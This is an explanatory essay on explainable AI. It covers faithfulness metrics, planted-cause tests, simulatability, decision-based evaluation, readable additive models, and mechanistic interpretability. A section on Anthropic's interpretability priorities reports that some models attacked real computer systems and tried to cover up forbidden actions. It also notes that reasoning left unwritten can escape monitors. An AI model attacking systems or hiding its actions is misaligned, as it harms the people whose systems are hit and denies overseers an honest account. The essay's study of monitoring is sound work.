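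Researchers need both measures because either one alone can mislead. For example, a model might assign a 95% risk to anyone who has a recent default or no income. If an applicant has both and the explanation names only the default, deleting the default changes nothing, because the missing income still produces a 95% risk. Comprehensiveness is therefore zero. The sufficiency test keeps only the default and also gets 95%, which shows that the default is enough by itself. The explanation is correct about the default but incomplete, because it omits the missing income.

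A fair comparison also requires explanations that name about the same number of features. An explanation that lists all 17 items on the application gets a perfect sufficiency score, because keeping every item leaves the input unchanged.

A harder problem is that every loan has a length, so to "delete" the length, the software has to replace it with another value, such as zero months, the average length, or the length of another applicant's loan. As with the baseline for Shapley values, each choice can give a different score. The forest's training data contains no zero-month loans, so its output for one may have little to do with how it scores real applications.

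Text has the same problem. Deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves a normal phrase with the opposite meaning, but deleting five words from a sentence may leave nonsense. If the model's answer then changes, the deleted words may have been important, or the model may just respond unpredictably to broken sentences.

Hooker and colleagues suggested in 2019 that researchers retrain the model on inputs with the supposedly important features removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the retrained model is a different model and may have learned to use other clues. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, want developers to design models whose explanations are easy to test. One way is to train a language model on texts with random words missing, so that it treats such texts as ordinary inputs. This is probably the best solution for a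 developer, but it doesn't help a bank that has bought a finished model.

Even with realistic inputs, these measures test only which features an explanation lists. The statement that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion" would get the same score as any other sentence about the balance. Madsen and colleagues also point out that the faithfulness of importance scores varies with the task and the model, so a good result on film reviews is little reason to trust the same method on loans.

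### Planting a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a cause into the model and checking whether the explanation includes it. Experimenters did this with watermarked photographs of cats and dogs, and with hints given to language models. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail classifier can be used the same way. Its makers know that it uses race and gender, so they know that an explanation that omits them is misleading, even if it sounds sensible to a lawyer.

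*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes an experiment with two models, one trained with toxic online comments and one without. An auditor had to decide from explanations whether a model's training data included such comments. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features that people can try to describe in words. The researchers knew which model was which, so they could check every answer.

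A second model that lacks the planted cause is an important control. Without it, the watermark experiment would have seemed to show that heat maps can reveal when a network relies on a watermark.

Researchers must also check that the model learned the feature they planted. They can do this by altering the feature and seeing whether the output changes. A network may be trained on dog photographs that mostly carry a watermark and still classify the animals by their ears. An explanation that omits the watermark would then be correct, but the test would count it as a failure.

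The main weakness of testing with planted causes is that they tend to be simple and known in advance. A method that finds a rule about race may miss an effect that depends on eight features at once. Success with one kind of planted cause may also not carry over to another, as Cheah and colleagues found with hints and single words. Failure is more informative than success, because if a method can't find an obvious planted cause, there is little reason to rely on it for unknown ones.

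### Predicting the model on changed inputs

A true explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in other cases, a property called simulatability. To test it, a researcher shows readers the explanation of the 48-month refusal and asks what the forest would decide if the same person wanted the money for 24 months, or had more in the checking account. The researcher then runs the forest on those cases and compares its decisions with the readers' predictions.

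Some readers must make these predictions without the explanation, because people can get many of them right using common sense. If this group is right 70% of the time and readers with the explanation are right 85%, the explanation improved accuracy by 15 percentage points.

The choice of changed inputs decides what the test can detect. Someone who had read the substitute rules for the bail classifier might predict its answers for real defendants very well. But if the researcher changes only a defendant's race, the reader will predict the same answer as before, because the rules don't mention race, and will be wrong whenever the classifier's answer changes. A researcher who doesn't think to change race will miss the deception, because race and the other factors normally go together in ordinary test cases.

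A true explanation, such as the full record of the forest's calculation, can also fail the test if readers can't use it. A poor result may mean that the explanation is false or that it is too technical, and researchers need one of the other tests to find out which.

Bansal and colleagues warn against treating people's ability to predict a model's output as the final goal, because an explanation that improves it may not help them make better decisions. In the apartment-price experiments, for example, seeing the multipliers helped people guess the model's output but didn't help them price apartments.

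### A blind test with swapped decisions

People can often explain either of two opposite outcomes, and it is possible to test directly whether a particular set of explanations has this problem. The following procedure is an illustration, using loan decisions:

1. Choose 400 applications, half of which the model approved and half of which it refused.
2. For each application, have the same writer explain the actual decision and the opposite one, with the same information and in about the same number of words.
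3. Hide the decision and show a reader both explanations in random order.
4. Ask the reader which decision the model made.

Readers who guess will be right about half the time. With 400 independent answers, guessing scores between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so a score in that range is not good evidence that readers can do better than chance.

A score of 50% means that the explanations give these readers no usable information about the decision, so by Bayes' rule, reading one leaves the odds unchanged. An applicant who receives an explanation has no more reason to believe it than to believe the opposite letter, which the bank could have sent just as easily.

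The score could even be below 50%. If the real reasons for a model's decisions tend to sound absurd, readers may prefer the invented explanation. Selecting explanations for plausibility would then be worse than choosing at random.

A high score is harder to interpret. Suppose a banker who has never seen the model writes both explanations. For a very weak application, the argument for refusal will be more convincing, and readers will choose it. The model probably refused it too, so the readers will be right, but only because the model and the banker usually agree. The banker's explanations could score 80% even though the banker knows nothing about how the model works.

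The banker's score is therefore a useful comparison. If explanations from a system with access to the model also score 80%, they tell readers no more about the decision than good guesswork does. If they score 90%, the extra ten points might come from the model's actual reasons or from the writing, for example if a language model that has seen the real decision writes a more detailed defence of it. The test can't show that a stated reason caused the decision. To show that, researchers have to change the model's inputs or inner workings.

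No published experiment seems to have followed exactly this procedure. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) probably comes closest. Participants guessed whether songs from old Eurovision contests had finished first or last, then saw a supposed AI system's predictions and could change their answers. For each song, ChatGPT had written one explanation for first place and another for last place, built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

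Software, rather than a real model, chose the predictions so that half were wrong and many contradicted the participant's first guess. Participants saw each song's prediction with one explanation, and nobody asked them to work out which prediction a system had made. The right score on that task would have been 50%, because the software chose its predictions without regard to the explanations.

The study had 80 participants, half of whom saw explanations. That half followed the system's suggestions less often and were more critical of its performance, but said they trusted it more. This is another reason to be careful with ratings, although only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and the group with explanations was already slower and more accurate before seeing them.

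### Judging an explanation by the decision it improves

Guo and colleagues think researchers should first decide what an explanation is for. In their view, an explanation is valuable if it helps someone make a particular decision better. To specify the decision, researchers list the possible actions, the unknown fact that determines which action is best, the score for each combination of action and fact, and the information available at the time.

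In one example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy without knowing whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy that finds the disease scores 1, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0, and not taking a biopsy scores 0.5. With these scores, a biopsy is the better choice whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

Guo and colleagues define three values. The table applies them to invented figures for loan officers, whose score is the percentage of correct decisions.

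| Value | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | Best possible use of the applications, minus the best decision without reading any | 80 − 70 = 10 points |
| Human-complementary | Best possible use of the applications, minus the best use of the officers' own decisions | 80 − 76 = 4 points |
| Behavioural | Officers with explanations, minus officers without | 75 − 74 = 1 point |

The "best possible" figures are the scores of an imaginary decision-maker who knows exactly how often each kind of applicant repays. Without reading any applications, this person would approve everyone and be right 70% of the time, because 70% of applicants repay. With the applications, they would be right at most 80% of the time, since some people default for unforeseeable reasons. The 76% is their score when they see only the officers' decisions and know how reliable the officers are.

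An experiment alone would find only the one-point gain, which seems disappointing. The other two values help explain it. If the applications could have added almost nothing to what the officers already knew, no explanation would have helped much, and the task would have been a poor choice. Here there was more to gain, so the researchers should examine the explanations or how the officers use them. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, recommends calculating the theoretic and complementary values before running the full experiment.

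The imaginary decision-maker, who can use all the information in an application, gains nothing from a feature attribution. Software calculates the attribution from the application and the model's prediction, so the attribution can't add any information about the applicant. Such explanations are useful only because people can't extract everything from an application themselves, which fits Simon's view of human limits. A test therefore has to include real readers or a realistic model of them.

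Guo and colleagues reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' reviews and found that the explanations had changed people's accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Almost none of the explanations contained useful information beyond what people's own decisions reflected. Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted this disappointing result, which is plausible, but they made that claim after they knew the result.

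They also reanalysed the experiment on fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model improved people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words improved it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. People were poor at this task and the model was good at it, so the random highlights probably helped by making people follow the model more. Those highlights were valuable by the decision standard, even though they didn't show which words mattered to the model.

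The standard therefore measures usefulness, and it tests truth only if the right decision depends on how the model works. The audit for toxic training data was such a decision. Explanations with one or two internal features didn't improve the auditor's accuracy, while those with three, four and five improved it by 2, 3 and 4 points. The information in the explanations stopped increasing at three features, and by then it was nearly enough for the best possible decision. The auditor was failing to use most of it. (The auditor was a language model standing in for a person, so people might have done better or worse.)

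An applicant who is refused a loan also has to decide what to change before applying again, and the right choice depends on the model. A researcher could score each explanation by whether the change it suggests leads the model to approve the loan. A false explanation would often fail this test, even if it sounded sensible.

Experimenters must also tell participants how they will be scored. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman complains that researchers often give people one goal and judge them by another. For example, Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus to participants who got more than 90% of the reviews right, but compared average accuracy. Someone who needs a few lucky guesses to pass 90% may reasonably take risks that lower the average.

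The approach needs a known right answer, which a bank doesn't have for the applicants it refused. The score may also leave out things that matter to the person deciding. A reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI adviser that correctly predicts a student will regret studying physics. If the adviser explains that the department treats women badly, she might enrol anyway to challenge it. If decisions are scored by how much students regret them, the explanation would have made hers worse. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory would have to allow for explanations that show people the score itself is wrong.

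## Explaining decisions, understanding the whole model, or testing results

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia. But the rule matched the records, because hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

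The most accurate model was a neural network. It had learned from the same records, so it had probably picked up the same pattern, but nobody could read it to find out. The researchers decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they didn't know what other patterns of this kind it had learned. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe this case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, where they return to the problem with a model that is both readable and accurate.

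### Reading a whole model

Their model is an additive model, the kind whose charts Kaur and colleagues showed to data scientists. It gives each patient a score and turns the score into a probability of death:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Here b is a constant, and each f is a curve that the training procedure learns for one feature. A curve can have any shape and is easy to chart. Caruana and colleagues also included some terms that depend on two features at once. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its "curve" has only two values, and the value for "yes" was lower.

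As an invented example, suppose a patient without asthma has a score of −2.2, which gives a 10% risk of death. If asthma contributes −0.4, an otherwise identical patient with asthma has a score of −2.6 and a risk of about 7%. The asthma term lowers the score of every patient with asthma by the same amount, so a doctor can find the error for all of them by looking at one chart. The developers can then delete the term, or replace it with a value that doctors consider sensible, without changing the other curves.

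Explaining predictions one patient at a time could easily have hidden the error. For an 80-year-old with asthma and very low blood pressure, the model predicts a high risk, and a short explanation names age and blood pressure, which is correct and plausible. For a 30-year-old with asthma and normal test results, the model predicts a low risk, and the explanation names youth and the good results. Asthma has a small effect, so both explanations may omit it. A full attribution would include the −0.4 for asthma, but the reader might accept it, reasoning that people with asthma see their doctor regularly and get help early.

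Testing the predictions on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error either. The asthma patients in those records also received intensive care, so the model would have predicted their outcomes correctly, and deleting the asthma term would probably have made it look slightly less accurate. The danger arises only when a hospital acts on the prediction and sends such patients home. A trial could detect the harm, but possibly only after some of them had died.

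The chart helps only if someone looks at it and knows enough to object. Most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study missed the planted jump in income at age 38. Doctors already knew the right answer about asthma, but they would find it harder to spot an error on a question that medicine hasn't settled.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who designs readable models, argues that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well. Her main reason is that an explanation matching the black box perfectly would be the same model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its readers can't tell which ones.

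This is a good argument against simplified copies of a model, such as the linear ones that LIME fits. It's less convincing against statements that are incomplete but true. "The forest would have approved an 18-month loan" can be exactly right without reproducing the forest, as long as someone has run the forest to check. But the applicant can't tell from that statement whether the forest has learned something as misleading as the asthma rule.

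Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for data whose features have a clear meaning. The pneumonia results support her, since the additive model scored 0.857 and a random forest 0.846 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) cites several studies that looked for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability and found no clear one. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* mentions a tool that uses 137 variables to predict re-offending. Researchers could predict its output fairly well from just two variables, the person's age and number of previous convictions.

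The case is much weaker for text and images. Each of the 17 items in a loan application means something on its own, but a single pixel in a photograph doesn't, so a separate curve for each pixel would tell a reader very little. Babic and colleagues favour simple models for critical decisions, but note that a simple model can match a complex one only if the data have a simple underlying structure. That structure can be hard to find even when it exists. They don't expect the developers of the largest models to switch to simpler ones.

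Readable models can also grow too large to understand. Zerilli calls a model "fathomable" if a person can take in all of it at once, and "intelligible" if they can inspect it only piece by piece. Random forests are intelligible by this definition, but *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) counts them as black boxes. Both descriptions fit the forest that refused the 48-month loan, because each of its questions is clear but nobody can take in all of them at once. Since each application has only 17 items, the bank should at least try an additive model first.

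### Looking inside a neural network

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to recover a readable account of a large network after training by finding the calculations that particular parts carry out. Its advantage over most explanation methods is that researchers can change a part and see whether the output changes as their account predicts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether passing such tests means that an account is the only correct one.

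They trained tiny networks on a task called XOR, in which the right output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Many formulas do this, for example:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

These give the same output for every input but use different intermediate steps. An explanation of the network has to identify the steps it uses and the neurons that carry them out.

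Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits, which are parts of a network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. For each circuit, they then listed every way to interpret its neurons as logical steps that was consistent with the neurons' activity. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

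They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They then altered those neurons to see whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including some for each formula. Most of the explanations from the two searches were incompatible, because they described different calculations or put the same calculation in different places.

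The problem worsened in slightly larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation did not settle which reading to accept either.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, but they add that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

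How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. As Méloux and colleagues point out, someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that reliably lets them do so. That isn't enough for an auditor who wants to know why the network refused someone, because if thousands of incompatible explanations would pass the same test, passing it is weak evidence that the network works as described.

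Researchers can test an explanation method by applying it to a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues had already found that some heat maps looked much the same after they randomised an image classifier's learned numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found something similar for language models. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from trained models and from models whose numbers were random instead of learned. An automatic scoring method rated both sets of features as similarly easy to interpret.

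Some of those features may be real, since even a random network responds differently to different words. So the fact that a feature is easy to name doesn't prove that the model learned it in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), also by Méloux and colleagues, compares such results to a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found "activity" in a dead salmon. A researcher who finds a meaningful pattern in a trained network should check how often the same method finds one in a random network.

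### A change of plan at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work. Over the past year, it has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that do this, although the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

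Urgency is another reason for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more of that reasoning. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the situation influenced it.

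Because these questions are about single decisions, the team has moved some of its effort from understanding whole models to explaining particular actions, using evidence from inside the network. If that evidence is presented as text, it needs the same checks as any other rationale.

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of specific problems on which it could measure progress. The two decisions don't prove that fully understanding a large network is impossible, but people who have to rely on one in the next few years should not count on having that understanding.

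### Judging a model by its results

Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, questioned the value of explanations at an event in Sydney in 2017. He pointed out that people also decide first and explain when asked, and that their explanation may not be the true one. If a bank says it refused a loan because the applicant had too little collateral, that may be right, or the real reason may have been skin colour. The applicant can't tell from one explanation, but someone who looks at many decisions can find the bias.

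Buijsman summarises the arguments of several philosophers who have reached similar conclusions about medicine. Alex London thinks that preferring an explainable model to a more accurate one can harm patients, because the less accurate model may miss diseases or lead to unnecessary tests. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that doctors may trust a system if it comes from a reliable process, which takes more than a good test score. A program that rated people's criminality from their faces might do well on a test, but it would not be reliable in their sense, because experts would have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality.

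Babic and colleagues give this position a moral basis by distinguishing two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood only because the donation service will test it for a disease he fears he has. This explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't, so the people responsible for a model should offer normative reasons instead.

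They compare this to an American appeals court, which normally accepts the facts that the trial court established and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what actually motivated the judge. They think patients can likewise ask whether a queue for kidneys is fair without knowing how the software produced it. Suppose the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the next 50 go to healthy Black patients in their twenties, including Tom in place 57. Nobody needs to examine the model to see that this queue is hard to defend.

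The comparison with a court also shows the limits of this view. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. Similarly, if a model refuses someone because of race, sound reasons for the decision don't remove the objection to what produced it. An appeals court also reviews written reasons for the particular case. Babic and colleagues think people, not software, should generally write justifications, which would be expensive for a bank with millions of applicants. They suggest some decisions might need a justification only when the person affected asks for one.

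Another of their examples is a simple, fully transparent method for allocating organs that is fair except that it slightly reduces a patient's chances if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show, correctly, that understanding a system doesn't always increase trust. But the reader distrusts this method because they can read it. Someone who looked only at results wouldn't find the fault unless they thought to compare patients by the colour of their cars.

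### What overall results miss

Suppose the lender tests its forest on 10,000 applications and finds that it is wrong 24% of the time. A software fault had put someone else's bank balance in ten of the applicants' files. Even if all ten decisions were wrong as a result, the fault added only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. The margin of error in a test of this size is about 0.8 points, so nobody would detect the fault from the error rate. If the explanation of each decision stated the balance, the ten applicants could immediately see that it was wrong.

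The table compares what the three approaches could detect in this and some other cases.

| Fault | Explaining one decision | Understanding the whole model | Testing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant's file contains the wrong balance | Yes, if the explanation states the balance | No, the model itself is fine | No, the effect is too small |
| Asthma lowers the predicted risk of death | Only if asthma appears in the explanation and the reader objects | Yes, if the model is readable and a doctor checks it | Not with records from the same hospitals |
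| The lender refuses women more often than similar men | Sometimes, by changing the applicant's sex and running the model again | Sometimes, but other features can stand in for sex | Yes, by comparing many decisions |
| Borrowers' behaviour changes after training | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, but only once enough loans have been repaid or defaulted |

An honest lender would need all three methods, because none of them can detect every fault in the table. If it could use only one, the choice would depend on which fault it feared most. A regulator who suspects widespread discrimination should start by testing results, while a borrower who suspects a mistake in their own file needs an explanation of the decision.

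### The case for requiring explanations

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about results should want explanations, because an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when a person has the final say. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort when the system was better.

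Explanations may not solve this problem. Buijsman admits that feature attributions and counterfactuals have done little to improve people's decisions in most experiments. He argues that people in these experiments had not really received an explanation, because they were no better at predicting what the model would do afterwards. This is a reasonable reading, but it means that only a few studies support the claim that good explanations would help. In one of them, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on it more, and continued to do so after it became less accurate.

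Buijsman's other arguments would hold even if explanations did not improve the results. People have an interest in speaking up for themselves and in holding those with power over them to account. A lender that publishes its model's purpose, error rates and known biases gives the public grounds to object to the whole system. That information doesn't help an applicant who accepts every fact in the file but thinks the lender drew the wrong conclusion, because the applicant has to know the lender's reasoning to argue against it.

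Buijsman proposes that opaque models could still be used in important decisions if they were given a different job. At one health insurer, a system automatically pays the claims it scores highly. An employee examines the rest without its help, so every customer whose claim is rejected can ask a person for the reasons. In another example, a system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests to doctors, rather than telling them whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctors then use the test results to explain their diagnosis.

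The sepsis system is the better solution, because anyone can check a test result without knowing why the software suggested the test. The insurer still depends on its employees' explanations of their own decisions, and people often explain their decisions wrongly. Employees also know that a claim reached them because the system didn't approve it, which may make them suspicious before they open the file. A bank could still copy the insurer's arrangement by letting its forest approve loans but never refuse them. The 48-month application would then go to a loan officer who hadn't seen the 70% estimate.

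### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

If people can't give a reliable account of their own decisions, it may seem unfair to demand one from a machine. Zerilli argues that a machine that takes over a human role should normally meet the same standard as the person it replaces. When a town council bans tall buildings, for example, people accept the explanation that the councillors believed tall buildings would spoil the local parks and wanted to protect the parks. Nobody asks for brain scans. The explanation cites a belief and a desire but leaves out almost everything that happened in the councillors' heads.

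Zerilli thinks an explanation of this form is often enough to judge a machine's decision, provided it predicts what the machine will do. For example, a parole system might "believe" that people who have committed serious offences and are over 21 are high-risk, and "want" to assign each prisoner a score. Zerilli doesn't claim the system literally has beliefs. The description is useful if people can use it to predict the scores, and their predictions should be at least as accurate as the ones they can make from human explanations. If the description showed that the system treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of danger, a prisoner could challenge the score without understanding the network's individual neurons.

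The condition about prediction rules out a rationale that merely sounds good. But a description can predict well and still name the wrong cause, as the substitute rules for the bail classifier did. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a system predicts re-offending from ethnicity but the software that explains it gives age as the reason. A prisoner who read that explanation would not know there was something to challenge.

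Peters has a more fundamental objection to the comparison with people. When people give a reason, they commit themselves to it. A recruiter who says that an applicant lacked experience will face criticism if she then hires someone with even less. She therefore has a motive to make experience count from now on, even if it played no part in the first decision. A post-hoc justification can thus become a real cause of later decisions. The software that explains a model normally has no influence on the model, so its mistakes remain until a programmer corrects them.

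As evidence, Peters cites later experiments on choice blindness. People who had explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen tended to pick that face when they saw the pair again. In another experiment, people accepted altered answers about a political policy, and the change in their views was still detectable a week later, especially if they had given reasons for them. The effect is not reliable, though. In Argentina, hardly anyone changed their vote after defending altered answers.

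Peters also argues that people's reasons must be fairly reliable because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. This is less persuasive, since a rejected applicant usually sees only one of a recruiter's decisions and can't compare it with the rest. The recruiter may also commit herself to a bad reason. Even if she follows it in later decisions, that doesn't tell the applicant she has already rejected what counted against them.

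Peters doesn't claim that people are more transparent than machines overall, and knows of no experiment comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. But the argument does show that evidence of people giving false reasons doesn't prove they are as opaque as machines. It also suggests that if a bank tells an applicant that it refuses loans longer than 36 months, it could add that limit to its system and apply it to everyone. That might make the forest less accurate, but the next applicant could rely on the stated reason.

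### A defence of approximate explanations

Hatherley and colleagues defend the use of approximate explanations of models in medicine, where the stakes are high. They think both sides of the debate have wrongly treated opacity as one problem with one solution. An approximate explanation can't solve every problem that opacity causes, but it may help doctors predict a system's behaviour, catch its mistakes or justify their own decisions. Like the ideal gas law, it can be useful without being strictly true. Patients already rely on doctors whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a diagnosis.

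Their best evidence is a 2024 study of radiologists who looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists using the system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than without them. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. According to Jin and colleagues' theorem, a person and a model together can outperform both the person and the model alone only if the person does this. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

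The evidence on understanding is mixed. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model would respond to changed inputs. Buijsman cites the same experiment as one of those in which explanations did little to improve how people relied on a system or how well they performed overall. These findings are compatible, because someone may understand a model better and still not make better decisions with it.

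Hatherley and colleagues also recommend combining explanations with information about the institution behind a system, such as who designed it, what data they used, where it is known to fail and what they did to prevent bias. This would help a doctor who has to justify following the system's advice. It's also a sensible precaution, since some studies they cite found that explanations made people more likely to follow a system uncritically, and that empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones.

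The radiologists may have benefited because they could check the heat map against the X-ray. If it highlights a spot on the lung, an expert can look at that spot and decide whether it is a lesion. The map is then useful for showing where to look, even if it poorly explains how the network reached its answer. A doctor treating a pneumonia patient can't check a low risk score this way. The doctor can confirm that the patient has asthma, but nothing in the patient's file would show that the model had wrongly treated asthma as lowering the risk.
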